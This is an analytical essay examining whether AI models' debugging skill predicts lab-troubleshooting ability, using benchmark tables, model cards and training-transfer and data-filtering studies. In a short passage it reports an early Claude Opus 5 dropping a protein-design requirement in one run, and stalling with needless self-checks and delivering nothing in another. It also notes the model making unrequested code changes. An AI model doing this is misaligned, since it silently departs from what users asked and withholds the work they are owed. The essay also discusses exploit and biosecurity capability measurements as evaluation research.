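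Troubleshooting failed chemical syntheses is a reasonable test of whether models have one shared ability, because developers have few public benchmarks to aim at. Leading models outscored experts on the UK AI Security Institute's private chemistry questions. This result fits a shared ability better than it fits the view that models improve only on the exact tests developers can see. It is weaker evidence against the view that developers train each skill separately, since they could have trained their models on other chemistry problems. New questions about unusual faults in teaching-laboratory experiments, with unpublished answers, would be a stricter test.

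Changes in a developer's training priorities would also help show whether debugging and chemistry troubleshooting rely on one shared ability. If they do, both scores would rise when a company doubled its spending on debugging but kept its chemistry training, model size and pretraining data the same. Only the debugging score would rise if the two are correlated just because developers tend to improve both at once. Claude's record in software and mathematics is a rough version of this comparison, but Anthropic changed many things between models and has not published how much training it devoted to each field.

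Researchers can avoid that problem by changing a model's training and testing it before and after. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports better software scores after training that contained no software tasks. This is hard to explain if each skill has to be trained separately, although the result comes from a single training run.

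## Models that are strong in code but not in the laboratory

A dissociation is a case in which a model is strong in one domain and weak in another. One well-measured dissociation would refute the claim that debugging and laboratory troubleshooting depend only on a single capability. Scores that rise together are less informative. They would not prove the claim, even across a hundred models, because developers may have improved every skill at once.

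The best evidence would be a pair of models in which one is clearly better at repairing programs and the other is clearly better at diagnosing blank gels. If two models tie in code but differ in biology, the evidence is weaker, because the coding test may be too easy to separate them.

Even a swap can mislead. Larger models usually retain more facts, so a small model built for code may do badly in biology because it is small. Margins of error are also wider for a difference than for a single score. If two scores have independent margins of a and b, the margin on the difference is

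√(a² + b²),

so two scores with margins of 6 points each have to differ by about 8.5 points before the gap is clear. Chance exceptions are likely too. Four models make six pairs, which on four tests gives 24 comparisons, and about one of these would pass the usual 95% standard even if the models were equally good.

When a model is strong in code but weak in the laboratory, this also refutes only the simplest version of the shared-capability view, because a model that reasons well but lacks facts about enzymes and reagents would show the same pattern.

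### Four open models

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) compares Meta's Code World Model with three other models that anyone can download. Meta wanted to know whether releasing its model would add to existing risks. The models date from 2025, and *CWM* (2025), the technical report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, already mentioned the assessment that September. All four are well behind the leading models of late 2026, but the comparison is useful because two of them specialise in code.

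Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, received an unusual amount of training in debugging. Its developers recorded how variables changed, line by line, as more than 120 million Python functions ran, and trained the model to predict those changes. They also trained it on 3 million records of an AI agent working on software. In about 45% of these, the agent had to repair a program that the developers had deliberately broken, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a statement. BioLP-bench also plants an error in a working laboratory protocol, so Code World Model should benefit if training in finding planted errors carries over from code to protocols.

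The other specialist is Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. The general models are OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Scores in the table are percentages, with 95% margins where Meta calculated them.

| Test | Code World Model | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, developers' scores | 65.8 | – | 62.4 | – | – |
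| Cybench, best of ten attempts | 25.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 | – |
| BioLP-bench | 17.7 ± 2.7 | 12.5 ± 2.3 | 25.0 ± 3.1 | 15.9 ± 2.6 | About 38 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 23.8 ± 6.2 | 25.7 ± 8.0 | 40.7 ± 8.3 | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 22.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7 ± 5.8 | 38.5 ± 6.8 | 47.4 ± 6.2 | 41.8 ± 6.7 | 33.0 |
| WMDP chemistry questions | 64.6 ± 4.5 | 65.9 ± 4.6 | 73.3 ± 4.3 | 76.5 ± 4.2 | – |

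The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, has 200 questions on practical troubleshooting. The 408 WMDP questions test chemistry knowledge, and a model could answer all of them without being able to explain a low yield. Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges, is the closest thing to a coding test that Meta gave all four models, but it is a poor substitute for a debugging benchmark. Qwen3-Coder leads Maverick on Cybench by three challenges.

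Code World Model and gpt-oss-120b are the clearest example of two models with similar coding scores but different biology scores. Their scores for repairing software are close, though the comparison is not quite fair. Code World Model produced several candidate repairs for each problem and submitted the one it ranked highest, and the gpt-oss-120b score covers only 477 of the 500 problems. In biology, gpt-oss-120b leads by 7.3 points on BioLP-bench (margin 4.1), 16.9 on the virology test (margin 10.4) and 14.7 on the molecular biology test (margin 8.5). These margins treat the errors as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so the true margins are probably narrower.

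Comparison with Maverick, a general model, does not clearly show that specialising in code makes a model worse at biology. Maverick did no better than Code World Model on BioLP-bench, and its lead on the virology test is well within the margin. Its lead of 9.1 points on the molecular biology test only just exceeds the margin of 8.9. Code World Model's score on that test also varied by 3.5 points across the six system prompts (standing instructions) that Meta tried.

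Reasoning may explain more of the differences in the table than specialisation does. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting, while Qwen3-Coder and Maverick have no such setting. In OpenAI's tests, raising the setting from low to high increased gpt-oss-120b's score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, from 47.9% to 62.4%. Maverick and gpt-oss-120b have similar knowledge of biology, scoring 86.4% and 86.3% on the WMDP biology questions, but gpt-oss-120b finds the mistake in a protocol far more often. Code World Model scores only 78.1% on those questions, yet it matches Maverick at finding mistakes, perhaps because its developers trained it to reason before it answers. These results roughly fit the idea that troubleshooting needs both reasoning and factual knowledge, but four models are too few to establish it.

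Model size explains at most some of the gaps. Code World Model has about a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, which may have limited its knowledge. But Qwen3-Coder had the lowest score on BioLP-bench despite having about four times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b.

In the same table, both code specialists roughly match or exceed the human experts on the virology and molecular biology tests, even though their developers built them for programming. Their pretraining data probably contained biology too, so these scores may owe little to skill in code, although a supporter of one shared capability could argue that this skill brought a good deal of biology with it. Both tests also let a model choose from a list of answers. On BioLP-bench, which requires a written diagnosis, both specialists scored less than half as high as the human experts.

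Qwen3-Coder, a coding specialist, had the highest score on one laboratory test, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions that Meta wrote about the order of steps in protocols, including which step is missing. It scored 51.0%, just ahead of gpt-oss-120b with 50.3%. Training on code may help here, because putting steps in order is more like programming than explaining a blank gel is. But the lead is far too small to confirm that, and Code World Model, another coding specialist, came last with 43.6%.

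### A specialist and a generalist from one company

Models from the same company allow a closer comparison because they probably share more of their training methods. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a model with a coding-focused pretraining mixture. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fast general model, released a few weeks later, with a general-purpose pretraining mixture. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers the same tests for the company's flagship model.

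| Test (scores in percent) | Grok Code Fast 1 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-bench | 19.9 | 39.0 | 47 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 28.7 | 54.5 | 60 |
| WMDP chemistry questions | 52.7 | 77.5 | 83 |
| WMDP computer-security questions | 62.1 | 81.4 | 79 |
| Cybench | 22.5 | 30.0 | 43 |

The code model scored about half as high as Grok 4 Fast on both biology tests, even though xAI let it use tools such as search and expected this to help. The gaps are too large to be chance. On the virology test, the gap is nearly 26 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if xAI used the same 101 text-only questions as Meta.

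The comparison includes no evidence that Grok Code Fast 1 is the better debugger. The model also did worse than Grok 4 Fast on the two tests of computer security, which are much closer to software than to biology, so it may be weaker overall. It may also be smaller, since TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* describes its design as new and lightweight.

TechDevNotes reports that Grok Code Fast 1 scored 70.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 8.4 points above gpt-oss-120b. In biology and chemistry the order reverses, with gpt-oss-120b ahead by 5.1 points on BioLP-bench, 12.0 on the virology test and 20.6 on the chemistry questions. If a single shared capability determined all these scores, only errors or differences in testing could explain the reversal. The testing did differ, because xAI ran the software test with its own program for editing and running code, and a better program of that kind can easily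 add 8 points. The chemistry gap is harder to dismiss. Since the chemistry questions test facts, the gap suggests that the code model lacked domain knowledge.

### Comparing a model with its own general level

Another way to deal with models that are weaker all round is to ask how much better or worse a model does in one domain than its overall level would predict. Epoch AI does this with its domain-specific indices. Its general index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts a score of

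1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

To calculate the software index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates C from software benchmarks alone. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model with a general index of 155 and a software index of 160 does as well on software as expected of a model with a general index of 160. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and an invented slope of 0.1, it would score about 62% instead of the 50% expected from its general index.

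In May 2026, Epoch AI found from these indices that Claude models are relatively strong at software and weak at mathematics. The software advantage appeared in most generations, but the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general indices. On the same invented benchmark, one point changes the score by only about 2.5 percentage points, so the mathematics gap in these two models is small. The gap is also relative to other AI models and does not mean that Claude is poor at mathematics by human standards.

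Long chains of reasoning help in both software and mathematics, and developers can check answers in both automatically. If a model's abilities in two such similar fields differ even slightly, its abilities in debugging and chemical synthesis could differ more. Epoch AI's indices cover software, mathematics and computer security but not biology or chemistry, so they cannot be used to test this. Epoch AI's general benchmark collection had almost no security benchmarks either, so Epoch AI added 34 to build the security index. A laboratory index would probably need a similar effort, with enough models tested on at least two suitable benchmarks.

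Such an index could also misstate a specialist's advantage in software. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may have a low general index despite being very capable in its own domain. Part of the model's apparent advantage in software could therefore come from its weakness elsewhere. But the general index includes the software benchmarks, so a high software score also raises the general index and makes the gap look smaller.

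### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that Anthropic chose not to target cybersecurity tasks when training the model. The card's account of the training data mentions no similar omission for biology or chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, is a good comparison because its overall capability is nearly the same. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index, Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. The table also includes Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced. For two of the coding tests, Anthropic gives scores for Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.

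| Test (scores in percent) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 46.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 (Fable 5) |
| ProgramBench, after one session | 80 | 83 | 84 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 47 | 59 | 56 |
| Finding and fixing errors in protocols | 59.6 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| Extending a protocol | 62.3 | 78.4 | 68.1 |
| Organic chemistry | 50.4 | 61.6 | 58.9 |

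In code, Opus 5 and its stronger relatives are nearly tied. In biology, Opus 5 is ahead on the virology test and well ahead at extending protocols, but behind at fixing them. It is also ahead in organic chemistry, where the tasks include working out a molecule's structure from measurements, planning a synthesis and predicting products. None of those tasks starts from a failed synthesis.

The protocol-fixing scores are the most relevant to transfer from debugging. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 10 points, while the score for fixing protocols rose by 1.5. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from the same company, scored slightly higher than Opus 5 at fixing protocols (62.3%) but much lower on FrontierBench, a set of hard computer tasks (17% against 44.4%). But if the protocol test has about 125 questions, as ProtocolQA2 does, each score has a margin of error of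 about 8.5 points, and none of the differences on it is clear. On the virology test, which also concerns failed experiments, Opus 5 scored 12 points higher than Opus 4.8. The large improvement in code therefore came with a large improvement on one biology troubleshooting test and hardly any on the other.

Anthropic still judges Mythos 5 to be the better model for open-ended biology, partly because of three trial runs. In each run, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one attempt. An early version of Opus 5 made the other two attempts. In one, it dropped the requirement to avoid binding to the similar protein and delivered 17 designs. In the other, it spent its time on elaborate checks of its own work, was silent for the last eight hours, and delivered nothing.

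The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 5* that the failed protein designs are not evidence of weaker ability, since a sensible user would have stepped in, changed the instructions or tried again. Anthropic's coding results partly support this objection. On FrontierCode, Opus 5 scored lower at its highest effort settings because it made changes that the task did not need, and a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss. Opus 5 seems to overdo the work in both domains, so the failed protein designs are poor evidence of a gap specific to biology.

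### Skill without specific training

Anthropic says that any cybersecurity skill in Opus 5 probably comes from general improvement rather than targeted training. If so, this is an example of a model gaining a skill that its developer did not set out to teach, and people hope or fear that models will gain laboratory skills in the same way.

Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 supports the claim. In a test on open-source programs, Opus 5 found at least one flaw in 79.4% of cases, compared with 38.5% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos 5. In a test that required turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

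Mythos 5, however, succeeded in 88.4%. It also produced 13 complete attacks in the open-source test, against 4 for Opus 5. The two models have the same general index, so general ability alone should not explain this gap. Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which is close to ordinary debugging, but not at exploiting them, which is more specialised. Thezvi attributes part of the gap to the missing cybersecurity training and suspects that Mythos 5 is also better because it is larger. Anthropic's results cannot separate these explanations.

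Opus 5 could also have had a good deal of incidental practice at finding security flaws, even if it was "not deliberately trained" to do so. It learned from public web pages and text generated by other models, and both probably include discussions of security flaws. Training a model to repair programs will also expose it to some of the faults that attackers look for. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for the rise in scores since Opus 4.8, but it describes transfer between two kinds of software work. Diagnosing a blank gel or a low yield is much further from debugging, and repairing code gives a model far less incidental practice at it.

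## What happens when training adds code or removes biology

Anthropic changed many things between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so outsiders cannot tell what made Opus 5 better at finding security flaws. Every comparison of finished models has this problem. Researchers can avoid it by taking identical copies of a model, training one of them differently and testing them all. If the only difference is that one copy practiced on code, and that copy diagnoses more blank gels, the practice caused the improvement.

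Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, used both methods and got different results. They first compared 18 openly released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains used in that training and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Models trained this way only on code seemed to be an exception, because they gained 15.4 points on mathematics as well as 9.5 on code.

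Most of that gain in mathematics came from one model, whose score in school arithmetic rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. Its developers had built it for code, but before reinforcement learning it solved only 0.5% of a set of easy programming problems, probably because it didn't give answers in a form the grader could read. When Hu and colleagues ran the training on code themselves, mathematics scores did not improve overall.

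### Practice in one domain at a time

In these controlled runs, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems and the third on 40,000 questions from other subjects. The training method and settings were the same for all three. The programming copy earned a reward when its program passed every test, and the other two when they gave the right answer. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

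| Test | Before | After mathematics | After code | After other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Programs that use many libraries (BigCodeBench) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
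| Medical research questions (PubMedQA) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| Finance (FinBench) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics raised two of the programming scores by about 4 points, roughly as much as it raised the arithmetic score. Training on code caused a statistically significant drop in the combined score on medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. If programming and medical reasoning drew on one shared capability, training on code should have improved performance in medicine at least a little.

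But that copy did not consistently improve at programming. It gained 14 points on BigCodeBench and lost 12 on HumanEval, so it is a poor test of how better programming affects performance in other fields. Its PubMedQA score rose 4.6 points, while its MedQA score fell. In its usual form, PubMedQA gives the model a research abstract and asks what the study found, while MedQA requires the model to remember medicine. A gain on PubMedQA alone would be consistent with better reasoning and no new medical knowledge. However, the gain is smaller than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 6 points for PubMedQA's standard test set of 500 questions. The other two copies also went up on PubMedQA and down on MedQA, so practice on code may not have caused this pattern.

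Large gains can be misleading too. Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a different model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems cannot have taught it that much medicine. The training probably taught it to finish its reasoning and clearly state many answers it had already learned. A gain in laboratory troubleshooting after practice on code could have the same cause, so researchers would need to check how many answers were unreadable before the training.

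Hu and colleagues think that skills transfer between domains whose problems require similar reasoning. To measure similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve up to 100 tasks from each benchmark and had GPT-4o label each step as planning, carrying out an operation, checking and so on. If p and q are the shares of one kind of step in two domains, the divergence between the domains is

Σ (p − q) ln(p / q),

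where the sum runs over all kinds of step. It is zero if the shares are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-heavy subjects, and 0.69 between code and those subjects. This fits the lack of transfer from code to medicine. It does not explain why mathematics helped code but code did not help mathematics, because the divergence is the same in both directions.

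Laboratory troubleshooting could resemble debugging, because it follows much the same steps, or answering medical questions, because it needs many facts. To find out which is closer, researchers could label the steps that models take when they diagnose blank gels and low yields, and compare them with the steps in the other two tasks.

### Six kinds of reasoning

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found more transfer, using larger models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers prepared 3,000 practice problems in each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation. In simulation, the model reads a short program and, without running it, works out its output or the input that would produce a given output. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each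 domain, then tested every copy on all six.

Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even after training on a different domain, while scores in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on the same domain. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. The researchers saved each model at intervals during training and kept the version with the best average across all the tests, which may have favoured versions that transferred well. The science tests consist of exam questions, so the gain in science may not extend to troubleshooting failed experiments.

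The simulation result is the most relevant to debugging, which involves working out what a program will do. Zeller, for example, found the stray 0 by comparing what his program did with what it should have done. Practice in writing programs did little to improve simulation, even though both tasks involve code. Transfer from repairing a program to explaining a blank gel would have to occur between much less similar tasks.

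Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. The models' pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any reasoning task helped them use what they had already learned. The data contained less from the other three domains, so the models had to learn new skills there. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not vary the pretraining. If it is right, training on code should help a model with textbook problems like the esterification that stops at 67%. It should help less with problems that depend on tacit knowledge, because pretraining text contains little of it.

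Skills can transfer very unevenly between domains. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from another developer, and GURU-32B started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained mainly on mathematics, while Cheng and colleagues trained GURU-32B on all six domains. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher on graduate-level science questions (55.7% against 50.6%) but far lower on a set of logic puzzles (0.5% against 45.2%). The two models differed in more than their training domains, but a gap of almost 45 points is hard to attribute to anything except training on such puzzles.

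The difficulty of the practice problems also matters. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on either a full range of mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. Training on mostly hard problems led to a higher score in contest mathematics (21.7% against 15.8%) but a lower one on HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%). The scores on a harder programming test were almost the same. If debugging works similarly, training a model only on very hard bugs may improve its debugging but make it worse at easier tasks in other fields.

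### Practice on mathematics in larger models

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether larger models get more out of practice. They used models from the same family as Cheng and colleagues, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained them on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Let L be the share of new mathematics problems that a model gets wrong and C the computing power spent on practice. The results closely followed

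log L = −k log C + E,

where k measures how quickly the model learns and E sets its starting level. Larger models had a higher k, although the advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters.

Larger models therefore learned more mathematics from the same amount of practice. But scores for programming and science rose only marginally, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A general improvement in reasoning should have raised scores in these subjects too. The programming test had 164 problems and the science test 200 questions, so each score has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. A real gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed, but one as large as the gain in mathematics probably would not.

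Models that practised on code mostly wrote programs instead of repairing them, and none of the three studies tested whether a model could explain why an experiment had failed. The training was also narrower than what leading developers now use. In the 2026 training run, an agent's software scores rose without any software tasks, which suggests that broader practice may transfer better.

### How missing knowledge can hide a shared skill

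A small model may show little transfer even if its reasoning is the same in every domain. Suppose it answers correctly only when it knows the relevant facts, which has probability k, and also reasons correctly, which has probability r. If the two are independent, its score is

r × k.

Suppose practice on code raises r from 0.6 to 0.7 in every domain. If the model knows 90% of the facts it needs in code, its code score rises from 54% to 63%. If it knows only 20% of the facts it needs in medicine, its medical score rises from 12% to 14%, a change most tests would not detect. If it knew 80% of those facts, its medical score would rise from 48% to 56%.

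The model that Hu and colleagues trained scored 26.1% on MedQA before any practice, so it probably knew little medicine. Its failure to improve on MedQA is weak evidence about how practice on code would affect a model that knows far more. Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the results of Tan and colleagues. Their largest model has 48 times as many parameters as Hu's and presumably knows much more science, yet practice on mathematics hardly raised its science score.

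### Removing biology before pretraining

Researchers can also take knowledge away and see what else the model loses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could be misused. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents about sensitive biology removed.

To find those documents, they used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final part. The weak filter was the same in the main part. In the final part, it discarded only the flagged documents that a small text classifier labelled as on the subject, about 5% of the total. They repeated some of the remaining text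 for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount.

The word list included routine laboratory materials, including *Taq* DNA polymerase (the usual copying enzyme in PCR) and a common liquid for growing cells. The strong filter would have discarded a harmless PCR protocol that mentioned the enzyme and one other listed term, so the filtered models probably saw less routine laboratory writing as well as less sensitive biology.

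| Test (scores in percent) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, answers shown together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Sensitive biology, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
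| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Guessing would give 25% on both biology tests. When the model had to judge each answer separately, the strong filter lowered its score to that level. When it could see all four answers together, it kept more than half of its original advantage over guessing. Some of that advantage may come from clues in the answers, since always choosing the longest one scored 46% on the original set of questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but subtler clues may remain.

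To check whether the filtered models had seen too few multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra practice on almost 99,000 of them. Both models' biology scores rose by about 2 points, but the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so the weakly filtered model seems to have lacked knowledge.

The other scores hardly changed, apart from a 7-point rise on LAMBADA with the weak filter. So a model can lose much of its knowledge of one part of biology and remain about as good at other tasks, though the tasks tested mostly need general knowledge, common sense and careful reading. O'Brien and colleagues did not test debugging or long chains of reasoning, and their models were too weak for most current software benchmarks.

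### Removing medicine but keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but kept the rest of biology. They tried discarding whole documents and also tried replacing only the medical words and phrases with a blank marker.

A model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with individual words blanked out. When the researchers discarded whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. With either method, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not fall noticeably, but blanking out words slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology. Some loss is to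 be expected because biology and medicine share many facts, and removing biology would probably weaken a model's knowledge of biochemistry in the same way.

The filtered models answered some common health questions fluently but incorrectly. One model explained that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. It could still link a symptom to possible causes, as a diagnosis does, but it lacked the medical knowledge to name the right ones. A model without laboratory knowledge might likewise respond to a blank gel with a well-organised list of possible faults that omits the real one.

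Rathi and Radford also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on the filtered models separated medical words from other words almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model, but they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Troubleshooting depends on such distinctions within a field. For example, a student troubleshooting PCR needs to tell a spoiled ingredient from damaged DNA, because the two require different fixes.

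Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, so being larger did not make up for the missing text, at least at the small sizes tested. Rathi and Radford warn that much more capable models might learn from the few relevant passages that a filter misses, or from examples in the prompt.

### How much improvement carries over without the data

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare estimate of how much general improvement carries over to a subject missing from the training data. The models it studies learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data of some models, then tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations, measured by the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

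As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered model, which had no viral proteins in its training data, improved by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% interval from 13% to 60%). Some of its improvement may have come from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which this filter left in. On other proteins, the two models' scores rose by almost the same amount (0.232 unfiltered and 0.231 filtered).

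Transfer also depended on the prediction task. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of protein stability. Stability depends on physical forces that act in every protein, so a model can learn much about it from other proteins. Laboratory troubleshooting skill may likewise transfer better for faults that follow from general principles than for faults specific to one reagent or organism.

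The 36% figure shows that researchers can measure the size of a shared part, but it does not apply directly to troubleshooting because these models do not read protocols or diagnose failures. The same calculation would work for language models. Researchers would compare how much biology troubleshooting scores rise with model size in models trained with and without laboratory text.

### Putting the facts back

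O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their filtered models could use biology they had never learned. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on sensitive biology. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. An abstract supplies only information, whereas the chemical software in Crucible also performs calculations.

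This is some evidence that a model can use biological facts without having read them in pretraining. But the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand, so a model could often find the answer by reading carefully. Troubleshooting also requires reasoning from the facts. For example, a student who is given the equilibrium constant still has to work out why the yield of ester is low.

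The loss of biology scores also doesn't show that biology has its own way of reasoning. Suppose again that a score is r × k, and that r is 0.7 in every domain. If filtering reduces k, the share of biology facts that a model knows, from 80% to 20%, the model's biology score falls from 56% to 14% while its debugging score stays the same. Entirely shared reasoning can therefore produce the pattern one would expect if the domains had nothing in common.

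Giving the model all the relevant facts would test whether filtering removed only facts or also weakened its reasoning about experiments. If only facts were lost, its biology score should rise to 70%. If laboratory text had also taught it how to reason about experiments, r for biology might have dropped to 0.4, and the score would stop at 40%. The filtering results are evidence against the simplest version of a single shared capability, in which knowledge of the field hardly matters. They are consistent with both separate skills and a mixture of shared reasoning and domain knowledge.

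A more direct experiment would vary both debugging practice and laboratory text. Researchers could pretrain one model with ordinary laboratory text and one without it, then train a copy of each on debugging. All four versions would try to diagnose the same failed teaching-laboratory experiments, with and without a sheet of relevant facts. If software and laboratory troubleshooting share the same reasoning, debugging practice should improve diagnosis in both models when they have the sheet, but should help the model pretrained without laboratory text much less when it lacks the sheet. If debugging practice helps neither model even with the sheet, the skill it teaches is probably specific to code.

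Pretraining is the expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000, and those models are far smaller than the leading ones. They have released the models, so others could add the debugging practice at much lower cost. The models may be too weak to learn much from real software bugs, but the practice could reasonably start with simple faults like the one in Zeller's sorting program.

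## Can software debugging serve as a leading indicator?

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before another and helps to predict it, whether or not it causes the change. A barometer falls before a storm, for example, because the same weather system lowers the pressure and brings the rain. Debugging scores could likewise give early warning of progress in the laboratory, even if practice on code never helped a model to explain a blank gel, as long as developers consistently improved debugging before laboratory troubleshooting. The warning would fail whenever developers changed their priorities, so it would be less useful than one based on reasoning that both skills share.

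The case for watching debugging scores rests on four premises. The first is that software skill improves before skill in biology and chemistry, and the second is that the gap between software and the other two domains is stable. The third is that software scores predict biology and chemistry scores better than a model's release date or general index does. The fourth is that biology and chemistry scores track success in the laboratory.

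### Does software move first?

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models in software, biology and chemistry since late 2023, and its results suggest that the models' abilities in these fields advanced in a particular order.

| When | What the best models could do |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Complete under 5% of software tasks that take an expert an hour or more |
| Mid-2024 | Beat experts at written laboratory troubleshooting |
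| Late 2024 | Write workable protocols for some biology experiments |
| Mid-2025 | Complete over 40% of the hour-long software tasks |
| Mid-2025 | Beat experts at laboratory troubleshooting from images |

Going by these dates, a regulator who had waited for models to complete 40% of the hour-long software tasks would have been warned roughly a year after a model overtook the Institute's experts at written laboratory troubleshooting.

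But the milestones are not equally hard. A model needed to score only a little over 44% to overtake the biologists. An expert can presumably finish most of the software tasks, so a model that completed 40% of them was still well below human level. The formats also differ, since a troubleshooting question needs one written answer, while an hour-long software task needs a long series of steps, and one serious mistake can make the whole task fail.

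Shorter software tasks make a fairer comparison. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures software skill by the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives a horizon of about 100 minutes for the leading models of early 2025 and a doubling time of roughly four months. At that rate, the horizon would have been about 25 minutes in mid-2024. An expert probably needs less time than that to answer a written troubleshooting question. On tasks of equal length, models may therefore have been as good at software as at biology, or slightly better.

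If the milestone is useful help at the bench, software was clearly ahead. In a trial in the summer of 2025, novices who could consult leading models did not do significantly better on core laboratory tasks than novices who could not. So anyone who picks the milestones after seeing the results can make either software or laboratory work appear to come first. A fair test would have to fix the milestones beforehand and use the same format in each domain.

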